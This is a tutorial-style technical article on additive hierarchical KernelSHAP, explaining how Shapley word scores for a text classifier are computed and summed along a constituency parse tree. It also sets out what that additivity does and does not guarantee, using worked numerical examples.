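# Additive hierarchical KernelSHAP: summing Shapley values over a parse tree

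## What are Shapley values, KernelSHAP and a constituency tree?

Additive hierarchical KernelSHAP is a method for explaining the output of a text classifier. It gives each word a score for its share in the output, then scores each phrase in the sentence's grammatical structure by adding up the scores of its words. The word scores come from KernelSHAP, an algorithm from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In *GrammarSHAP* (2022), Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues built the summed version as a baseline for their own method and named it Additive KernelSHAP.

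KernelSHAP explains a trained classifier without changing it or needing access to its inner workings. It runs the classifier on altered copies of one text and compares the outputs. It turns those comparisons into word scores using Shapley values, which come from game theory. A constituency tree, a concept from linguistics, groups the words into phrases.

### A prediction as a game

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a payoff that several players produce together. Its basic object is a value function v, which gives the payoff v(S) that each subset S of the players would produce without the others.

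For a classifier, the players are the n words of a text and the payoff is the classifier's output, which may be the probability of a class such as "positive review" or the raw score from which the model computes that probability. Then v(S) is the output when only the words in S are visible, minus the output when no words are visible, which is how *HarsanyiNet* (2023) defines it for neural networks. The subtraction sets v of the empty text to zero, so the Shapley values account only for how the words change the output from its value on a blank text.

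For example, a sentiment model might score the two-word text "not funny", with higher outputs for more positive text. Using invented numbers, let v be −0.2 for "not" alone, +0.6 for "funny" alone and −0.8 for both together. Two words have four subsets, including the empty text, while twenty words have more than a million.

### Two ways of hiding a word

Most classifiers cannot run on a text with gaps, so each hidden word needs a replacement. The choice of replacement is part of the definition of v.

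Masking replaces every hidden word with a neutral token. BERT and related language models have such a token because much of their training consists of predicting the words it replaces. Evaluating each subset then takes a single run of the model.

Hidden words can instead be replaced with words from background data, a set of sample texts. If the third word is hidden, the third word of a sample text takes its place. The model runs once for each sample, and v uses the average output. The outputs are averaged because Lundberg and Lee define their scores using the expected output given the visible words, which is an average over everything that could plausibly fill the gaps. That average is hard to compute, so they approximate it by drawing replacements without regard to the visible words, which is correct only if the words of a text are independent of one another.

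Words in a sentence are not independent, so the patched texts are often incoherent. Mosca and colleagues also found a problem with the separator token in the input to BERT-type models. When a separator from the background data was used as a replacement, it changed the length of the sentence and received a high score for that reason. They dropped the background data and used mask tokens instead. Masking can also produce unnatural inputs, though, and a classifier fine-tuned on whole reviews may never have been trained on one that consists mostly of mask tokens.

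Some explanations use a neutral text written by hand. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explains the score that FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial text, gives a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings this quarter. The neutral version drops "strong" and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "quarter" with "year". FinBERT scores the real sentence at about 0.94 and the neutral one at about −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1.

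The value that stands in for an absent input can greatly affect the Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a toy model that multiplies two inputs. Both inputs equal 1, so the output is 1. If 0 stands in for either input when it is absent, each input gets a Shapley value of one half. If the stand-in for the first input is 1 instead, hiding that input changes nothing, and the whole output goes to the second. Both answers are valid because they compare the same prediction with different reference points.

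### The Shapley value and its axioms

Once v is fixed, we still need a rule for scoring each word, because a word's effect on the output depends on which other words are already visible. Revealing "funny" on a blank text raises the output by 0.6, but revealing it when "not" is already visible lowers the output by 0.6, from −0.2 to −0.8.

The Shapley value averages over these situations. Start from the hidden text, reveal the words one at a time in random order, and note how much v changes when word i appears. The average change over all possible orders is the word's score. (The words keep their places in the sentence throughout; only the order of revealing varies.) Written as a sum over subsets, the score is

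φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The bracket on the right is the marginal contribution of word i to S. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the words in S come before i in a random order, as Sarpong and Commey note. In a text of three words, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two words alone and 1/3 for both of them.

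The words in "not funny" can be added in only two orders. "Not" contributes −0.2 when it comes first and −1.4 when it comes second, so its score is the average, −0.8. "Funny" contributes +0.6 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, so its score is zero, even though adding it changes the model's output substantially in both orders.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions for every possible v:

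- Efficiency: the scores of all words add up to v of the full text.
- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference to every subset of the others get the same score.
- Null player: a word that never changes the output gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

Many authors call the linearity axiom "additivity". It concerns the adding of value functions, not the adding of words.

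Efficiency is the easiest of the four to check on real numbers. Chen and Guo report scores of 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They sum to 0.98, the difference between the real sentence at 0.94 and the neutral one at −0.04.

The uniqueness theorem singles out one way of dividing v, but it doesn't show whether mask tokens or background texts gave the right v. The proof therefore doesn't validate every explanation based on Shapley values, although people sometimes treat it as if it did.

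### How KernelSHAP computes the scores

The formula requires v for every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each word. KernelSHAP avoids computing v for all of them by using a regression to estimate the Shapley values. The idea comes from LIME, an earlier explanation method that fits a simple linear formula to a complicated model's behaviour around one input. In KernelSHAP that formula, called the additive surrogate, has one coefficient per word. Its value for a partly hidden text is a constant plus the coefficients of the visible words.

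1. Draw a number of subsets of the words, apart from the empty and the full one.
2. For each subset, hide all other words and run the model.
3. Give a subset with s visible words the weight (n − 1) / (C(n,s) × s × (n − s)), where C(n,s) is the number of subsets of that size. This weight is the Shapley kernel.
4. Choose the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the surrogate and the model's outputs, under the constraint that the surrogate matches the model exactly on the empty text and on the full text.

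The coefficients are the word scores. The constraint comes from the kernel, whose weight becomes infinite at s = 0 and s = n, which requires an exact match there.

Between these extremes, the kernel gives more weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. In a text of ten words, a subset with one or nine visible words has a weight of 0.1, and a subset with five has a weight of about 0.0014. Part of the gap arises because the total weight for size five is split among 252 subsets, while the total for size one is split among only ten. The total for size one is also nearly three times the total for size five. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes the sampled version of the algorithm slightly differently. There, the algorithm draws subsets with a probability proportional to the kernel and then counts every draw equally, which has the same effect as steps 1 and 3 together.

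In the "not funny" example, the only subsets besides the empty and full text are the two single words, which have equal weight. The model outputs −0.2 for "not" and +0.6 for "funny", which add up to +0.4, but the constraint requires the two coefficients to add up to −0.8. Least squares spreads the difference of 1.2 evenly, lowering each value by 0.6. This gives −0.8 for "not" and 0 for "funny", the same scores as before. The surrogate matches the model on the full text but is off by 0.6 on each word alone.

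It is not obvious that a linear fit to a non-linear model should return Shapley values at all. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, trace the result to a theorem that Charnes and co-authors proved in 1988. The axioms offer a quick way to see why it holds when the fit uses every subset:

The constraint on the full text guarantees efficiency. A least-squares solution is linear in the data it fits, which gives linearity. The weights depend only on the size of a subset, so two words that are interchangeable in v get equal coefficients, which gives symmetry. Many other weightings by size also satisfy these three axioms. Only the Shapley kernel, up to a constant factor, also gives a coefficient of zero to any word that never changes the output. The coefficients then satisfy all four axioms, and since only Shapley values do, the coefficients are the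 Shapley values.

A sample of subsets lacks this balance. By chance, one word may appear mostly alongside "not" and another mostly without it, so the coefficients vary from sample to sample. Covert and Lee show that these estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased, but in their experiments the bias was negligible compared with the random variation.

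The size of the scatter depends on the model. If v is a sum of one fixed amount per word, the fit is exact as soon as the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine the coefficients, according to *Shapley Values* (2025). *Shapley Values* also tests a non-linear v with four players. Excluding the empty and full subsets leaves only 14, so the exact values can be computed and compared with the sampled ones. In general, the sampling error comes entirely from the part of v that no sum over single words can reproduce.

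### Harsanyi dividends

In the example, the two words' separate contributions add up to +0.4, but the full text has a value of −0.8. The remaining −1.2 arises only when both words are visible. Game theorists call such an amount a Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi.

For a single word, the dividend m is v of that word. For a larger set T, it is v(T) minus the dividends of all smaller non-empty sets inside T. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes it as the additional benefit of a set of words over what they contribute individually or in smaller patterns, though a dividend can be negative. It follows that v(S) is the sum of m(T) over all sets T inside S. Each dividend therefore has an AND condition, since m(T) enters the output in full if every word of T is visible and not at all if any is hidden.

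| Visible words | v | Harsanyi dividend | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| "funny" | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| "not funny" | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The Shapley value splits the dividend m(T) of each set T equally among the words in T, so the score of word i is the sum of m(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i.

When the words of a text appear one by one in random order, m(T) enters the output when the last word of T appears, and the whole amount counts as that word's marginal contribution. Each word of T is equally likely to be the last of them, so each receives m(T)/|T| on average. Words outside T never complete it, so they receive nothing from m(T). By linearity, a word's score for v is the sum of its scores for the separate dividends. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) gives a formal proof.

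For "not", the formula gives −0.2 plus half of −1.2, which is −0.8. For "funny", it gives +0.6 plus half of −1.2, which is zero. A word's score therefore combines its own dividend with a share of every interaction in which it takes part, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much comes from each.

### Constituency trees

Linguists divide a sentence into constituents, groups of words that function as units, and these units nest inside one another. A constituency tree shows this nesting, with the whole sentence at the root, single words at the leaves, and one constituent at each node in between. A parser is a program that produces such a tree from a sentence.

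Mosca and colleagues used the Berkeley Neural Parser. Its documentation, of which ecosyste.ms hosts a copy, shows the output for the sentence "The time for action is now." Without the tags for single words, it looks like this:

(S (NP (NP The time) (PP for (NP action))) (VP is (ADVP now)) .)

Each pair of brackets marks a constituent, and the label after the opening bracket gives its type: S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase, VP for verb phrase and ADVP for adverb phrase. Apart from the whole sentence, the constituents with more than one word are "The time", "for action", "The time for action" and "is now". The words "action is" are adjacent but don't form a constituent, because no pair of brackets encloses just those two words.

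The parser searches for the tree with the highest score (Kitaev and Klein, 2018, *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*). A neural network trained on sentences with known trees scores each stretch of words combined with each possible label, and a tree's score is the sum of its constituents' scores. On newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of such sentences, the 2018 version reached 95.13 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of the parser's constituents that are correct with the share of the correct constituents that it finds. Roughly one constituent in twenty was wrong or missing.

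Some sentences also have more than one defensible tree. *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) opens with Groucho Marx's line about shooting an elephant in his pajamas, where "an elephant in my pajamas" is a constituent if the elephant wears them but not if Groucho does. It also lists titles that people treat as units but that are not constituents, such as *Love Actually* and *A Scanner Darkly*. If a method scores phrases along a tree, the parser's choice of tree determines which phrases get a score. In "The film was not funny", a parser that attaches "not" to the verb produces no node for "not funny", so the smallest constituent containing both words is "was not funny".

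People want phrase scores because words change one another's meaning. In *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, a review of 41 methods, Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) consider it an oversimplification to measure only the effect of single words in a text. In the two-word example, a reader who sees −0.8 next to "not" and 0 next to "funny" will probably conclude that "not" lowers the output by itself and "funny" has no effect. In fact, "not" alone moves the output by only −0.2, "funny" alone moves it by +0.6, and most of the negative output comes from the combination.

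## How are word scores added up into phrase scores?

KernelSHAP stops at single words. The simplest way to get from there to phrases is to add up the scores of the words in each phrase:

Φ(G) = Σ φ(i), summed over all words i in G,

where G is the set of words in the phrase and φ(i) is the score of word i. Φ(G) is the summed phrase score.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers were adding up Shapley values before anyone combined the idea with a parse tree. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) worked with models that make predictions from tables of data. One of their models predicts car insurance claims from 23 inputs in three groups: personal information, the driver's track record and information about the car. One way to score a group is to compute a Shapley value for every input and then add up the values in the group. They called the result "post-grouped Shapley",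 because the grouping comes after the calculation, and cited two earlier papers that used it.

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) described the same sum for text. They split a text into sentences and added up the token scores in each one. They called this the indirect method, as opposed to the direct method, which drops whole sentences and scores each as a single feature.

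Mosca and colleagues added the constituency tree in 2022 with Additive KernelSHAP, their baseline for GrammarSHAP. They describe the baseline method in only a few lines.

In all three papers, the sum is the alternative to a method that shows or hides the members of a group together. Jullum and colleagues wrote that there is no reason to prefer the sum.

Later methods also use this sum. *TokenShapley* (2025) traces a language model's response back to the context tokens it drew on, and it adds scores over both response tokens and context tokens. Adding over response tokens follows from the linearity axiom, because each response token has its own value function. The axiom doesn't cover adding over the context tokens in a sentence, which combines the scores of different players in the same game, as Additive KernelSHAP does with the words of a phrase.

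### The procedure

1. Parse each sentence into a constituency tree.
2. Match the parser's words to the model's tokens.
3. Choose which output of the model to explain and how to hide words.
4. Run KernelSHAP once on the whole text to get the word scores.
5. Work up the tree from the words, giving each constituent the sum of the scores of its parts.
6. Read the scores level by level, from single words to the full sentence.

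A review with several sentences has several trees, but the classifier produces one output for the whole review. KernelSHAP therefore has to run on the whole review, and an extra node above the sentences joins their trees into one. The parser runs only on the original text, not on the altered copies that KernelSHAP feeds to the classifier.

### Matching words to tokens

The Berkeley parser accepts only full words, while BERT breaks any word outside its vocabulary into smaller pieces, called subword tokens. Mosca and colleagues say their code reconciles the two but don't describe how.

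*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) describes how to group tokens into words for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. RoBERTa's tokenizer marks tokens that begin a new word, so the program can start a new word at each marker and attach the tokens that follow. Where a marker is missing, the program uses the spaces in the original text. This still left errors such as "dmnboasted", which the program had to cut back to "boasted". Matching tokens to words by character position is usually safer, since every word and token has a known start and end in the text.

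Character positions don't help when the parser's word boundaries cross BERT's token boundaries. The Penn Treebank, whose conventions the parser follows, splits "don't" into "do" and "n't". BERT's tokenizer splits it into "don", an apostrophe and "t", so the token "don" contains all of "do" and part of "n't". The easiest fix is to score "don't" as one word. This loses little, because "do" and "n't" normally sit side by side under the same node.

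Dividing the words differently for the parser would be a worse fix. The Stanford NLP Group's *parser faq* warns that the group's own parser is less accurate when the input doesn't match the treebank's tokenization. For raw text, PyPI's *Berkeley Neural Parser* page strongly recommends using the parser through spaCy, a language-processing library.

BERT also adds special tokens at the start and end of its input. They don't belong to any word, so any score they received would be missing from the tree, and the scores at the root would no longer add up to v of the full text. Keeping these tokens visible in every run avoids the problem.

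### Adding up subwords or hiding whole words

There are two ways to score a word that the tokenizer has split. *Explaining News Bias Detection* and *TopEx* (2023) compute a Shapley value for each subword token and add up the values within each word. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) treats all the subword tokens of a word as one feature, so it computes each word's score directly.

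The scores of all words add up to v of the full text whether the players are words or word pieces, but the individual scores can differ. The Shapley value splits each Harsanyi dividend equally among the players involved, so a word split into two players gets two shares of any dividend that involves both.

In the earlier two-word text "not funny", "not" scored −0.8 and "funny" scored 0, and each score included half of the pair's dividend of −1.2. If a tokenizer splits "funny" into two pieces, and neither piece has any effect without the other, three players share the −1.2. "Not" then gets −0.4 of it instead of −0.6, and the two pieces get −0.8 between them. The scores become −0.6 for "not" and −0.2 for "funny", even though the model's output on every combination of whole words is unchanged.

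*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) raises this objection for tabular data. Programmers often encode a variable with several categories, such as the type of a car, as a set of yes-or-no indicators, which changes the number of players. The paper calls the common practice of summing the indicators' Shapley values "generally not justified and false".

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, hiding one piece leaves the others visible. According to Google's documentation for BERT (mirrored on GitLink), this made hidden pieces too easy to predict during training, so Google released versions of BERT trained with all the pieces of a word hidden together. A classifier may also be able to recover a word from its remaining pieces. If so, hiding one piece changes the output very little, even when the word matters a lot.

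The practical effect is less clear. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared the subword and word levels on language models that return a probability for each possible answer. He measured faithfulness, for example by removing the highest-scoring features and checking how far the predicted probability fell. The results for the two levels were within 0.03 of each other. This is somewhat reassuring, but two explanations can be equally faithful on average and still disagree about a particular word.

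For a parse tree, whole words seem a better choice than word pieces because the leaves of the tree are words. Using whole words also gives KernelSHAP fewer features to score and avoids running the model on part of a word.

### Choosing the output and the way of hiding words

Phrase sums can differ depending on whether they are computed from a classifier's probability or its raw score. Delaunay gives the example of a hospital triage note with two warning signs, each nearly sufficient for an urgent classification. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability p falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Either sign therefore looks almost unnecessary on the probability scale when the other is present.

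Explaining a model's probability instead of its log-odds changes more than the scale of the scores. If the log-odds are a sum of one fixed amount per word, the words don't interact in log-odds, and a phrase's sum is the total of its words' fixed amounts, whatever the rest of the text contains. The probability is a curved function of the log-odds, so the words do interact when we explain the probability, and a phrase's sum then depends on the words around it.

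Delaunay tested KernelSHAP with log-odds and probability outputs. The log-odds version was significantly more faithful when he measured faithfulness in log-odds, but he found no significant difference when he measured it in probabilities. So the choice depends mostly on which quantity the reader of the explanation cares about.

A third way to hide a word, besides using mask tokens or background data, is to delete it and close the gap. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Delaunay found that deleting random words lowered the predicted probability by 0.195 on average, while replacing random words with a mask lowered it by 0.297. Since the words were random in both cases, the larger drop probably comes from the mask itself. The effect may well be smaller for the classifiers that Mosca and colleagues explained, because BERT was pretrained with many mask tokens and Delaunay's models with none.

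### A worked example

For example, the text "not really funny" has the tree [not [really funny]]. The numbers below are invented, and v is a raw score, so it can go above 1 or below 0.

| Visible words | v | Harsanyi dividend |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 |
| really | 0 | 0 |
| funny | 4 | 4 |
| not, really | −1 | 0 |
| not, funny | −3 | −6 |
| really, funny | 7 | 3 |
| not, really, funny | −3 | −3 |

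"Funny" alone is positive, "really" does nothing alone but strengthens "funny", and "not" makes the phrase negative. The dividend of "not" and "funny" is −3 − (−1) − 4 = −6. The six smaller dividends add up to 0, so the dividend of all three words is −3.

Splitting each dividend equally among its words gives the word scores:

- not: −1 + (−6)/2 + (−3)/3 = −5
- really: 0 + 3/2 + (−3)/3 = 0.5
- funny: 4 + (−6)/2 + 3/2 + (−3)/3 = 1.5

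We can check the first of these against the definition of the Shapley value. The three words can appear in six orders. "Not" changes the output by −1 in three of them, by −7 in one and by −10 in two, for an average of −5.

The tree then needs only two additions:

| Level | Units and scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | not −5, really 0.5, funny 1.5 |
| 1 | not −5, really funny 2 |
| 2 | not really funny −3 |

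The root's score of −3 equals v of the full text, as efficiency requires. "Really funny" scores 2, although the model outputs 7 when only those two words are visible. The difference comes from "not", because the two words' scores also include half of the −6 and two thirds of the −3, which gives 7 − 3 − 2 = 2.

In longer sentences the branches of the tree have different lengths, so we need a rule for which constituents appear at which level. One option is to define a constituent's level as the number of steps on the longest path from it down to a word. For the parser's example sentence "The time for action is now.", level 1 joins "The time" and leaves the other words single. Level 2 adds "for action" and "is now", level 3 adds "The time for action", and level 4 is the full sentence. Every word belongs to exactly one unit at each level, so the scores add up to the same total at every level.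 Mosca and colleagues number their levels from 0 for single words and show GrammarSHAP's scores for one long film review at levels 1, 5 and 8.

For texts of realistic length, KernelSHAP has to sample subsets of words, and the resulting errors in the word scores carry over into the sums. Zafar and colleagues explained each of their texts ten times and measured how much the top quarter of features overlapped between runs. The ranking of sentences by summed scores was often less stable than the ranking of tokens, so adding up many noisy scores doesn't necessarily cancel the noise.

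### What the parser changes

KernelSHAP computes the word scores without using the parse tree. The tree only determines which scores are added together, so in the example the word scores are −5, 0.5 and 1.5 for every possible tree.

Suppose the parser returned [[not really] funny] instead. The sums would be:

| Tree | Two-word phrase | Remaining word | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| [not [really funny]] | really funny: 2 | not: −5 | −3 |
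| [[not really] funny] | not really: −4.5 | funny: 1.5 | −3 |

In both trees the parts add up to the whole and the root matches the model's output, so checking the arithmetic can't reveal which tree is wrong. The wrong tree is also plausible, because people do use "not really" as a unit. A reader of that tree would conclude that a strongly negative phrase outweighs a mildly positive word, and would never see a score for "really funny". But the model's output for "not really" alone is only −1, the same as for "not" alone.

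You can add up the scores of any set of words, even words that no tree would group together. For example, "not" and "funny" sum to −3.5. A phrase's score therefore isn't evidence that the model treats the phrase as a unit, or that the parser was right to group its words.

A constituent with the right words has the right sum even if the parser made mistakes elsewhere in the tree. Correcting the tree doesn't require running the classifier again, since the word scores stay the same and only the additions need repeating. GrammarSHAP is more sensitive to parsing errors because it hides the words of each constituent together, so a wrong constituent changes the texts on which the classifier runs.

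The same flexibility means that trying other groupings takes little extra computation. On their poster, Mosca and colleagues suggest dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. With summed scores, one could compare the phrases from both kinds of parser after a single run of KernelSHAP.

How often the tree is wrong depends on the text. When *Structured Tree Alignment for Evaluation of (Speech) Constituency Parsing* (2024) retrained the Berkeley parser on the Penn Treebank, the parser reached an F1 of 94.4 on the development set, close to the original result. But those are edited newspaper sentences, and people mostly want to explain classifiers on text like film reviews. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (2019) tested parsers on other kinds of text. Adding BERT removed between 25% and 55% of their errors, but the reduction was generally no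 larger on unfamiliar kinds of text than on the kind the parsers had trained on, so a better language model doesn't seem to close the gap between newspapers and everything else. It is therefore worth checking the tree before relying on the score of a particular phrase in a review.

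## What does additivity guarantee about a phrase sum?

Mosca and colleagues justify adding word scores along the tree with a passing reference to the "additive nature of Shapley values". They don't define "additive" or derive anything from it. In work on Shapley values, the term can refer to efficiency, to the linearity axiom or to the surrogate that KernelSHAP fits. Only efficiency supports the sums, and it guarantees only that the scores of all the words add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, not that a phrase's sum measures the effect of that phrase as a unit.

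### Three meanings of "additive"

Efficiency fixes one total, v of the full text, and leaves open how that total divides among the phrases.

The linearity axiom is about adding value functions. If an ensemble averages the raw outputs of two sentiment models, each word's Shapley value for the ensemble is the average of its Shapley values for the two models. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, point out that linearity is a property of the scoring rule and not of the model, so it holds for non-linear models too. It also applies to phrase sums. If the Shapley values of the words in "really funny" sum to 2 for one model and 4 for the other, they sum to 3 for the ensemble. But the axiom doesn't cover adding the Shapley values of different words.

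Linearity alone doesn't guarantee that the score at the root equals v of the full text. The leave-one-out score, a simpler rule that Enouen and Liu list among the alternatives to the Shapley value, satisfies linearity. It is the change in v when a word is added after all the others. In the running example "not really funny", it gives −10 for "not", 0 for "really" and −2 for "funny". Adding these up the tree gives −12 at the root, while v of the full text is −3.

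A summed phrase score equals the additive surrogate's prediction for the phrase shown alone. The model's output for that phrase may be very different, because the surrogate has to match the model only on the empty text and the full text.

### What holds for every tree

Call a set of nodes a cut if it covers every word exactly once. Each level of the tree is a cut, but a cut can also mix large and small units. The parser's example sentence, "The time for action is now.", has eleven cuts. With exact Shapley values, the following statements hold for any model and any tree:

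- The root equals the prediction minus the baseline, the output with every word hidden. It contains all the words, and efficiency fixes their total.
- Every cut has the same total. Each word belongs to exactly one node of the cut, so its score counts once.
- Each parent equals the sum of its children. The children share out the parent's words without overlap.
- A phrase of null words scores zero. Each of its words scores zero by the null player condition.

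The rule for parents and children follows from the definition of a phrase sum, so it would hold even for random word scores. The rule for null words comes from a separate axiom. "Additivity" contributes only the total at the root and across each cut, which requires efficiency alone.

Efficiency is a weak requirement because scores can have the correct total without being reasonable. For example, if we ignored the model's behaviour on partly hidden texts and gave each of the three words −1, the root would still be −3 and every cut would still have the right total.

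The constraint on KernelSHAP's regression makes the root correct even when the individual scores are far off, so a correct root doesn't show that KernelSHAP drew enough samples. No similar constraint enforces the rule that a word with no effect scores zero, so a small sample can give such a word a non-zero coefficient.

### How badly the surrogate can fit

Shapley values are the best additive fit to the model under KernelSHAP's weights and constraint, but the best fit can still be poor. In a text of three words, the Shapley kernel gives all six partly hidden versions the same weight, so we can compare the errors directly:

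| Visible words | v | Surrogate | Surrogate minus v |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −5 | −4 |
| really | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| funny | 4 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| not, really | −1 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| not, funny | −3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| really, funny | 7 | 2 | −5 |

The surrogate's squared errors add up to 60. Always predicting 1, the average of the six outputs, would give 70, so the surrogate does only slightly better than a constant.

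Part of this is due to efficiency, the requirement to match the model's output on the full text. Without it, least squares would give −3.4 for "not", 2.1 for "really" and 3.1 for "funny". The squared errors would fall to 21.6, and the prediction for "really funny" would be 5.2, much closer to 7. But the three coefficients would add up to 1.8, so the root would no longer match the model's −3.

The errors come from interactions. In the surrogate, each visible word brings its own equal share of a Harsanyi dividend, even when the dividend's other words are hidden and the model's output contains none of it. For a set S of visible words, the surrogate therefore differs from v by

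Σ m(T) × |T ∩ S| / |T|,

where the sum runs over all sets T that have some words in S and some outside it, and |T ∩ S| is the number of T's words that are visible. For "really funny", the sum is −3 − 2 = −5, the error in the last row of the table.

People also read a score as the amount by which the output would fall without the feature. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the natural way to turn attribution scores into predictions. Hiding "really funny" should then lower the output by 2, from −3 to −5, but the output rises to −1. The phrase's sum of 2 matches neither its effect when revealed first, an increase of 7, nor its effect when revealed last, a decrease of 2.

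### Shapley residuals

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, propose a way to measure what a Shapley value leaves out. The score only averages a word's marginal contributions. The residual measures how much they vary, as follows:

1. Treat each subset of the words as a corner of a cube with one dimension per word. Each edge joins two subsets that differ by a single word.
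2. To score word i, label each edge that adds word i with its marginal contribution there, and label all other edges 0.
3. Assign a number to each corner, with 0 for the empty text, so that the differences along the edges come as close as possible to the labels in the least-squares sense.
4. Read off the number at the full text, which is the Shapley value of word i. The remaining errors along the edges are its Shapley residual.

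For the two-word text "not funny", the cube is a square, and the labels for "funny" on its four edges are 0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0. The best fit assigns 0.3 to each single word and 0 to the full text. "Funny" therefore gets its usual score of zero, but the fit is 0.3 too high or too low on every edge. This residual is a sign that the zero comes from cancellation.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. At a light level of 320 and hour 10, knowing the light level raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The light level's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04. Someone who saw only that number would probably conclude that the light level hardly matters.

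Residuals also apply to groups of inputs, because a group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where all three inputs equal 1 and hidden inputs average zero. Each input has a Shapley value of 1. The residual of x₁ is zero because it doesn't interact with the other inputs, while x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero residual. Their residual as a group is zero because they interact only with each other.

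A phrase has a residual of zero when none of its words interact with words outside it. Its summed score then equals both v of the phrase alone and the amount the output would fall if we hid the phrase. The surrogate can still be wrong about parts of the phrase. In the example, it predicts 1 for x₂ alone, but the true value is 0.

Kumar and colleagues' definition of this condition is slightly too weak. It covers only subsets that contain the whole group, and in those subsets two interactions with an outside player can cancel out. The definition then counts the group as separate from the rest even though the residual is non-zero.

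Computing residuals requires evaluating v on every subset, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 inputs, enough for a short sentence but not for most film reviews. Kumar and colleagues also left open whether residuals help people make better decisions. For longer texts, a rougher check is to compare the surrogate with the model on some masked copies that KernelSHAP didn't use for the fit. This measures errors in the output instead of variation in the marginal contributions, but over all subsets, both are zero exactly when no words interact.

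### When the model is itself additive

If v is a sum of one fixed amount per word, each word's score is its fixed amount. A phrase's value when shown alone, the drop in output when we hide it, and the surrogate's prediction then all equal the sum of its words' scores.

A linear model is the simplest example. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a preprint about tabular data, gives an input's score as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. This formula holds because the model is linear, so each input's marginal contribution is the same whichever other inputs are present. Thackshanaramana credits the linearity axiom instead, but Shapley values satisfy that axiom for every model.

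Hiding inputs by averaging over their likely values, given the visible inputs, can also create interactions that the model doesn't have. Kumar and colleagues show this with the model x₁ + 3x₂, where both inputs have mean zero and equal 1 in the example being explained. When the inputs are independent, their scores are 1 and 3. With a correlation of 0.5, the scores become 1.5 and 2.5, because seeing one input changes the expected value of the other. Mask tokens don't create interactions in an additive model, and neither do background words drawn independently of the visible words.

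Enouen and Liu use such conditional averages. They prove that Shapley values are enough to settle every question about which function in a set is the true one only if no function in the set contains interactions. They suggest training an additive model on the same data and being wary of Shapley values if that model is less accurate than the original.

The gap can be large. On a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, Enouen and Liu's image classifier reached 65.0% accuracy, while a version that added up separate contributions from small patches of the image reached 33.2%. They take this as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify the classifier's behaviour.

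They report no comparable experiment on text, but the same check is easy to run there, since an additive text classifier needs only one weight per word. However, accuracy depends on what the task requires, and a classifier may use interactions even when a simpler model would do equally well. Training the additive model to reproduce the classifier's outputs, which Enouen and Liu also mention, is more informative. Even then, the result describes a whole dataset rather than the particular review someone wants to explain.

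### Can a transformer be additive?

Most of these classifiers are transformers, such as BERT. Leemann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a transformer can't represent an additive model except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses texts that repeat one token. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with weights that add up to 1. If every token is "perfect", all the vectors are the same, so their average, and therefore the output, doesn't change with the number of copies. This contradicts an additive model, which would have to add another weight for each copy. The argument extends to several layers because each layer again receives identical vectors.

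A four-layer BERT behaved much like this. Leemann and colleagues report log-odds of 2.5 for "perfect" and 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive formula can fit these four texts if a word's weight depends on its position, with almost all the weight on the first word. But that formula would give about −2.6 for "worst perfect", where BERT's output was 0.0.

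The proof makes three assumptions that matter for KernelSHAP:

- It leaves out positional embeddings, which encode where each token stands. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size couldn't use them to undo the averaging.
- It treats the special token at the start of BERT's input as an ordinary token. If that token is different from the others, the average does shift as "perfect" repeats, so the argument no longer works as it stands.
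- It requires one additive formula to hold for texts of every length.

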